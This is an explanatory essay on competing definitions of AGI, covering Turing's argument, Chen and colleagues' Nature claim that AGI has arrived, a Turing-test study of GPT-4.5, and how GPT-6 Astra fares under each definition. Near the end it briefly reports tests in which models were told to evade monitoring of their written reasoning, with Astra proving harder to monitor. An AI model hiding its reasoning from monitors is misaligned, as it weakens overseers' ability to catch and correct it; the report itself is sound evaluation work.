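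This reply doesn't weaken the consequences argument as a reason to define AGI by capability. A hospital wants a system that works on its own patients, which is a capability. The system's process matters to the hospital as evidence of that capability. For people concerned with jobs or safety, it makes sense to define AGI by what a system can do and to use every kind of evidence to find out, including its internal workings. The definition needn't also tell researchers what to build, though Subasioglu and Subasioglu would like it to. A capability definition would be a poor choice for someone concerned about what people might do to a machine that can suffer, because a machine's capabilities may not reveal whether it can suffer.

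Consequences also depend on how people use a system. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat modest economic effects as evidence that AGI has not arrived, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But that estimate is a forecast, and companies can take years to reorganise their work around a technology that already works well.

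### Neutrality

An intelligent alien might have nothing like a human brain, and refusing to call it intelligent for that reason would be prejudice. Block and Searle both use Martians to make this point. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Sejnowski comparing the appearance of ChatGPT to the sudden arrival of a space alien that could talk to us "in an eerily human way". Under a capability-based definition, such a being can qualify regardless of how it thinks.

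A definition can require some internal organisation, however, without requiring a human one. Feser imagines someone who claims that a stone is intelligent and answers every objection by saying that intelligence needn't resemble ours. That is true, but it doesn't show that the stone is intelligent, and Feser concludes that we need criteria for when something is too unlike the human case to count. His own criteria mention concepts and reasoning but not neurons. Wang's requirement that a system adapt with limited knowledge and resources is another example, since an alien could meet it with any kind of brain.

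The neutrality argument therefore counts against definitions that require human-like processing but not against process-based definitions in general. It also counts against many capability-based definitions, because an alien might navigate by magnetic fields and predict the weather years ahead, yet fail most of the tasks in a list drawn from human psychology. Legg and Hutter's measure, which doesn't rely on such a list, is much closer to neutral.

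### Turing's polite convention

The argument from parity is that we judge other people by their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way. Turing used it in 1950 to answer what he called the argument from consciousness. He quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so.

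Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that solipsism might be the most logical view to hold, but said it makes communicating ideas hard. Two people will each believe that they think and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this continually, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

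Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers ask such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing expected Jefferson to accept a machine that kept answering this well, since the alternative was solipsism. He added that consciousness was still mysterious, but that his question about machines could be answered without solving the mystery.

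Turing was right that certainty that others think is too much to ask, but people have more than behaviour to go on when they credit each other with thought. Each person knows from their own experience that they think, and other people have similar brains and upbringings as well as similar behaviour. Someone can therefore reject solipsism without extending to machines Turing's "polite convention" of assuming that others think. Searle's objection concerned what understanding is, rather than how we know that others have it.

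### Chen and colleagues' case that AGI has arrived

Four academics at the University of California San Diego revived the parity argument in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), and answered yes. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy.

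They start from the claim, which Feser quotes, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It needs breadth (abilities in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they rely on clear cases instead: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

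Chen and colleagues observe that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Feser describes their reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when she infers measles from a fever and a characteristic rash. In Chen and colleagues' argument, the evidence is what language models do, and the proposed explanation is that they are generally intelligent.

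An article for the university by Erika Johnson describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What a system must do | Do leading models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Read and write at a basic level and converse adequately | Yes |
| Expert | Win gold at mathematical olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
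| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No |

Few people could meet the third tier, so Chen and colleagues don't require it. They also say that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, think as humans do or surpass human intelligence. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models provide.

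That last comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because a person who can do one task can usually do related ones, and this may not be true of a model. Testers therefore need broader evidence about a model than about a person.

Chen and colleagues also answer several common objections, including these five, which critics discussed on Daily Nous.

| Objection to language models | Chen and colleagues' answer |
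|---|---|
| They have no bodies | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent |
| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different |
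| They invent facts | People have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one |

Will Conner replied that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own. He added that people who think intelligence requires a body may mean that a system has to learn from how its surroundings respond to its actions. He also objected to the comparison with an oracle, because a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals in new situations. Daniel Story noticed a tension in the commentary, which defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias, although controlling a body is arguably one of those tasks.

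Ali Hasan pointed out that the answer about world models conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. The man in the room could answer questions about what would have happened if the hamburger had not been burnt, and Searle would still deny that he understood them.

Elisa Freschi argued that models make quite different mistakes from people, and that children's ability to learn a language from much less data suggests they learn in a different way. The chess example is also persuasive only to someone who already rejects Chollet's measure of intelligence, by which the player who needed one year is the more intelligent of the two, other things being equal.

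*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This is a good reason to report a machine's abilities separately, but one can still set a threshold for the whole collection, as universities do when they award degrees to students with very different marks.

### The Turing-test study

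Johnson reports that the four academics were working on their argument when Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at San Diego, found that judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, is a different person from Leon Bergen.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After up to five minutes, the judge had to say which was human. The researchers delayed the AI's messages to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. They analysed 1,023 games, with a typical conversation of eight messages.

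Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words.

| AI system | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
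| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

A system would score about 50% if judges couldn't tell it from a person. ELIZA's much lower score shows that the judges weren't simply guessing. Jones and Bergen conclude that both models passed when they had the persona, and call this the first evidence that any system has passed a standard test with three participants.

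GPT-4.5's score is impressive, but a model can't be more human than a human, so a score well above 50% must mean that the persona matched the judges' idea of a person better than many real people did. The same model scored half as much without the persona, though its intelligence presumably didn't drop by half. Jones and Bergen reply that being able to adopt a persona is part of what makes these models flexible. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because each time the model had to seem more human than a real person.

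The judges rarely asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they took a gap in someone's knowledge as a sign that the person was human, they tended to be right. So Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence. The test is therefore weak support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion, although their case for the expert tier doesn't depend on it.

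### Replies from the human case

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as comparable black boxes to be judged by their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from the human case, he writes, so people don't have to pass a test to count as intelligent. Language models are designed artefacts whose operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next token, is known. He thinks this principle is enough to explain their behaviour without attributing understanding or intelligence to them. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

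Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but his standard is too demanding. Under it, engineers who completely understood a machine could never call it intelligent, however it worked. His explanation is also less complete than he suggests. Lindsey and colleagues knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts tokens, but they couldn't tell from that whether it reached "Austin" by way of Texas. Leon Bergen similarly says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Even a full account of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence, just as it wouldn't settle whether Searle's robot had a mind.

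Tim Maudlin gave a more careful version of the reply on Daily Nous. He agreed that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but said that the inference must take account of everything we know. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making objects that only look like fruit. Likewise, what we conclude from good answers should depend on whether we know the speaker is an unaided human being or a machine that engineers trained to produce human-sounding text.

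Good answers can be much weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a machine than when they come from a person. To use invented numbers, suppose a judge initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to understand a subject or not, and that a speaker who understands it gives good answers 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand it might give equally good answers 1% of the time, while a machine trained on a great deal of expert writing might do so 60% of the time. After hearing good answers, the judge should be about 99% confident that the person understands, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99, but only 60% confident that the machine does, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

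The calculation also shows how better evidence could answer Maudlin's objection. If the questions were so new and difficult that a machine without understanding would succeed only 5% of the time, the judge's confidence would rise to about 95%. When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough, Maudlin said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output. But Shieber's calculations rule out a lookup table in any real machine that can sustain a general conversation.

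Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks the reasoning is circular, because engineers build language models to produce the same signs of thought that Chen and colleagues use to judge them. This objection is a good reason to discount fluent conversation as evidence. It matters much less for tasks whose success doesn't depend on seeming human, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

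In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter objected that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Policy or politics sometimes influences judges, but they leave this out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions can't learn it. Another contributor replied that developers could train models in other ways, such as having them argue simulated cases. Both claims are about what models can do, and testers could check them by comparing models' decisions with judges' in new cases.

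Much of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' reply is also about capability. They say that "AGI" originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that the models of early 2026 lacked it. Chen and colleagues could accept that standard and dispute the evidence. Feser would reject both sides' approach because he thinks computers only simulate intelligence, however well they perform. He compares computers with stage magicians, whose methods we know can't produce real magic. But this comparison assumes that a computer's methods can't produce intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

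In his talk outline *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chen says experts' reluctance to accept that AGI exists is partly conceptual, partly emotional and partly commercial. Even if he is right about their motives, this doesn't answer Maudlin's point about background knowledge.

The parity argument supports a way of testing, not a definition. Chen and colleagues compare their method with the way we infer that other people understand, and that inference makes sense only if understanding is more than the behaviour we infer it from. If "AGI" means only broad capability, testers still have to infer from a sample of tasks what a system could do on the rest, but they don't need to decide whether it understands any of them.

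## GPT-6 Astra judged by each kind of definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks. Within days Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's head, both said that AGI was here. Whether they were right depends on the definition, and for most definitions the published evidence is not enough to tell.

### The September claims

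At the launch briefing, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He was less definite about what AGI means, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a report reproduced in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This supports Willison's inference that the AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement had lapsed.

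Brockman was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

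Huang had already announced AGI in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which was Fridman's test for AGI. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang was using a different definition by then. He didn't give one, and the AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman named a threshold for the evidence.

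Without a threshold, it is hard to say why Astra should qualify and its rivals should not. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra ahead on most tests. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on a broad index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis (65.7 to 61.2) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (65.0% to 57.2%). Anyone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its broad test results should probably say the same of Fable 5.1.

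### How researchers responded

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus also shared ten criteria for AGI and said Astra met only one or two. The list comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who treated success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

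*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, yet he judged Astra by the ten tasks, some of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The tasks may well be too hard for a test of human-level ability, but Marcus and Brundage published them at the end of 2024, before the Hendrycks definition and long before Astra. He therefore chose between two existing standards rather than inventing a new one after seeing the results.

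Three other researchers gave Musser different reasons for doubting that Astra marks the arrival of AGI. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first objection is odd, because a machine that could do everything a capable researcher does would pass most capability-based definitions. The lack of a creative spark would matter under a definition that requires originality.

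Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the models' inefficiency. He says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple queries, and would learn better than people from far less reading. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns.

Agüera y Arcas still thinks, as he did in 2023, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes it possible to master all the others, because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text. Musser points out that this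 isn't true of people, since some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. He also says that many people who use the term "AGI" today either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

### Two scores on one test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, gave Astra two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. The scores differ because the foundation used two harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model acts, here by receiving the game's state and sending back moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six reasoning-effort settings, including these four.

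| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

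The lower figure is hard to interpret because very different performances can produce the same score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the formula when the benchmark came out in March. The score for each level is the ratio of a person's actions to the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A total of 62.7% could come from taking about 26% more actions than a person on every level, or from playing most levels efficiently and failing the rest.

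Astra's score depends on whether the harness, the software built around the model, counts as part of the system. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built software around it. The concern was reasonable, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

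OpenAI's adapter is different, because it contains no advice about any game. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly largely because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few written notes would also play worse. The score with the adapter is more informative than the official harness score about what Astra can do in ordinary use. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the official harness, which also gives every company's model the same conditions.

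Comparing models requires using the same harness for each. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and OpenAI states in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's own harness. The Next Web admits that its first report repeated the comparison without that caveat.

Other results also depend on what counts as part of the system. In a third setup, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote separate programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human players had no such tools. The AGI Society raises a similar point about a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had produced it. Astra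 only helped to formalise and check the solution, so it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof.

### A verdict for each definition

| Definition | Evidence needed | Evidence that exists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | A comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | High scores in mathematics and coding, reported by OpenAI, mostly without human percentiles | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI not established |
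| OpenAI's charter | Better results than people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench | None; the comparison with workers is untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten domains | Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only, as of August 2026 | None; untested |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Skill on new tasks, set against prior knowledge and experience | ARC Prize's figures of 62.7% and 99.9%, and its count of actions | At or above the typical person in one kind of game; untested beyond it |
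| A human-like process | Facts about the model's internal organisation | Some visible notes; OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture | None; untested |
| Searle's question | A correct theory of what understanding consists in | No agreed theory, and no relevant test score | None |

A high benchmark score does not by itself show how a system ranks against people. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and few mathematicians could do the same. That is strong evidence for one cognitive task, but the framework covers most cognitive tasks. The AGI Society says that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 does include a comparison with about 500 members of the public, which is a reasonable standard for games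 that nobody has practised, but learning a new game is also a single task.

The office-work results show fast progress, but again they don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how an experienced office worker would score. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on the tasks that don't need internet access. It took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. AutomationBench tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps, and Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

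OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to its charter, because experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. But the launch table contains no GDPval result for Astra, and EconoTimes (2026) noted on 28 October that OpenAI had reported none. Even a high score would not show that Astra is as autonomous as the charter requires. OpenAI says Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. The charter doesn't specify whether a system that waits only because its developer trained it to is still "highly autonomous".

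Memory is the most interesting domain for testing Astra under the Hendrycks definition, because GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of finding the right item in a record of up to about 500,000 tokens. It also describes an experimental feature of Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call both "capability contortions", and a strict grader might also give Astra a zero, which would be enough for it to fail the definition.

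Under Chollet's definition, the number of actions matters more than the score. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it learned these games from less experience than most people needed. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even on games they solved, and it calls the result a material milestone. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder described in March, but an average reduction of about half is large by either standard.

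The calculation includes prior knowledge as well as experience within the game. Outsiders can't estimate Astra's prior knowledge, because they don't know whether its training included similar games. Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet concerns this prior knowledge. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says Astra is not proof of AGI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

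If efficiency included money, Astra would look much worse. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and covered only a subset of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost more than $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### What outsiders can learn about process and mind

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's internal details or architecture. He said that whether a system stores its memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad was one of the "details", and that the real question was whether it learns and adapts as people would expect. This is a clear statement of the capability-based view of AGI. Under a process-based definition, whether Astra is AGI depends on those details.

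Outsiders have a little evidence of Astra's process from the notes it wrote in the standard harness. It used a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the state of a game and the moves it planned. A model's account of its own method is usually poor evidence, as Claude's explanation of its addition showed, but these notes are better because Astra had no other way to carry what it had discovered from one request to the next. They suggest that it represented each game as a set of rules, but they don't show how it worked the rules out. With the adapter, which produced the highest score, the evidence is incomplete because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

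OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, which it attributes partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Researchers would need to suppress or alter features inside Astra, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude, to find out whether it has, for example, the separate specialised parts that Subasioglu and Subasioglu require. Outsiders can't do this because the model is closed.

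No score bears on Searle's question, since the man in his Chinese room answers perfectly without understanding Chinese. A functionalist would want to know how Astra's internal states cause one another and its moves, and OpenAI's secrecy about the model makes that hard to find out, but full disclosure of the program would make no difference to Searle's argument.

### Two proposals for settling such disputes

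*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) argues that nobody can judge a claim that AGI has arrived until the category is defined. To choose a definition fit for public use, it proposes scoring each candidate on five criteria, then asking who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check this, and who may change the definition. By this audit, the definition in OpenAI's charter would be a weak public standard for judging Astra, since OpenAI wrote it, sells the model and published most of the relevant scores.

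Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks definition and Chollet's, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds stronger than it is because "well-educated adult" suggests a high standard, while the requirement of "many" tasks is easy to meet.

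The main objection is that people can fix different definitions in advance. Forrester set its criteria in August 2025 and concluded 13 months later that Astra met them. Marcus also used criteria he had published beforehand and concluded that Astra fell far short. Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system only to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general. Committing to a definition early stops its supporters from adjusting it to fit the results, but it doesn't make the definition a good one. The scoring procedure doesn't remove the disagreement either. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the criteria are not neutral, and that one person selected the definitions and scored them, with no independent test so far.

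Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather the field gave up AGI as its central goal. They argue that a vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. A vague goal also hides choices about values. For instance, a definition based on economically valuable work makes economic value the measure of success without any argument that it should be. They doubt that benchmarks such as ARC solve these problems, since companies compete for the top score and the press treats each record as news. That is roughly what happened with the figure of 99.9%. They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once, and letting more disciplines and communities help choose the goals.

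The opposing view is that an ambitious shared goal can sustain work that narrower aims would neglect. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase", and the term "AGI" gave the few researchers who persisted a common cause. That was a good reason to have the goal then, but it is a weaker one now that the pursuit of AGI attracts enormous investment. In practice, even if researchers stopped using the word, executives could still announce AGI, and the public would still want to know whether to believe them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' demand for specific goals suggests a better question to ask in reply, such as whether Astra can process a hospital's bills unsupervised with fewer errors than the hospital's staff. A hospital could test this on last year's bills.
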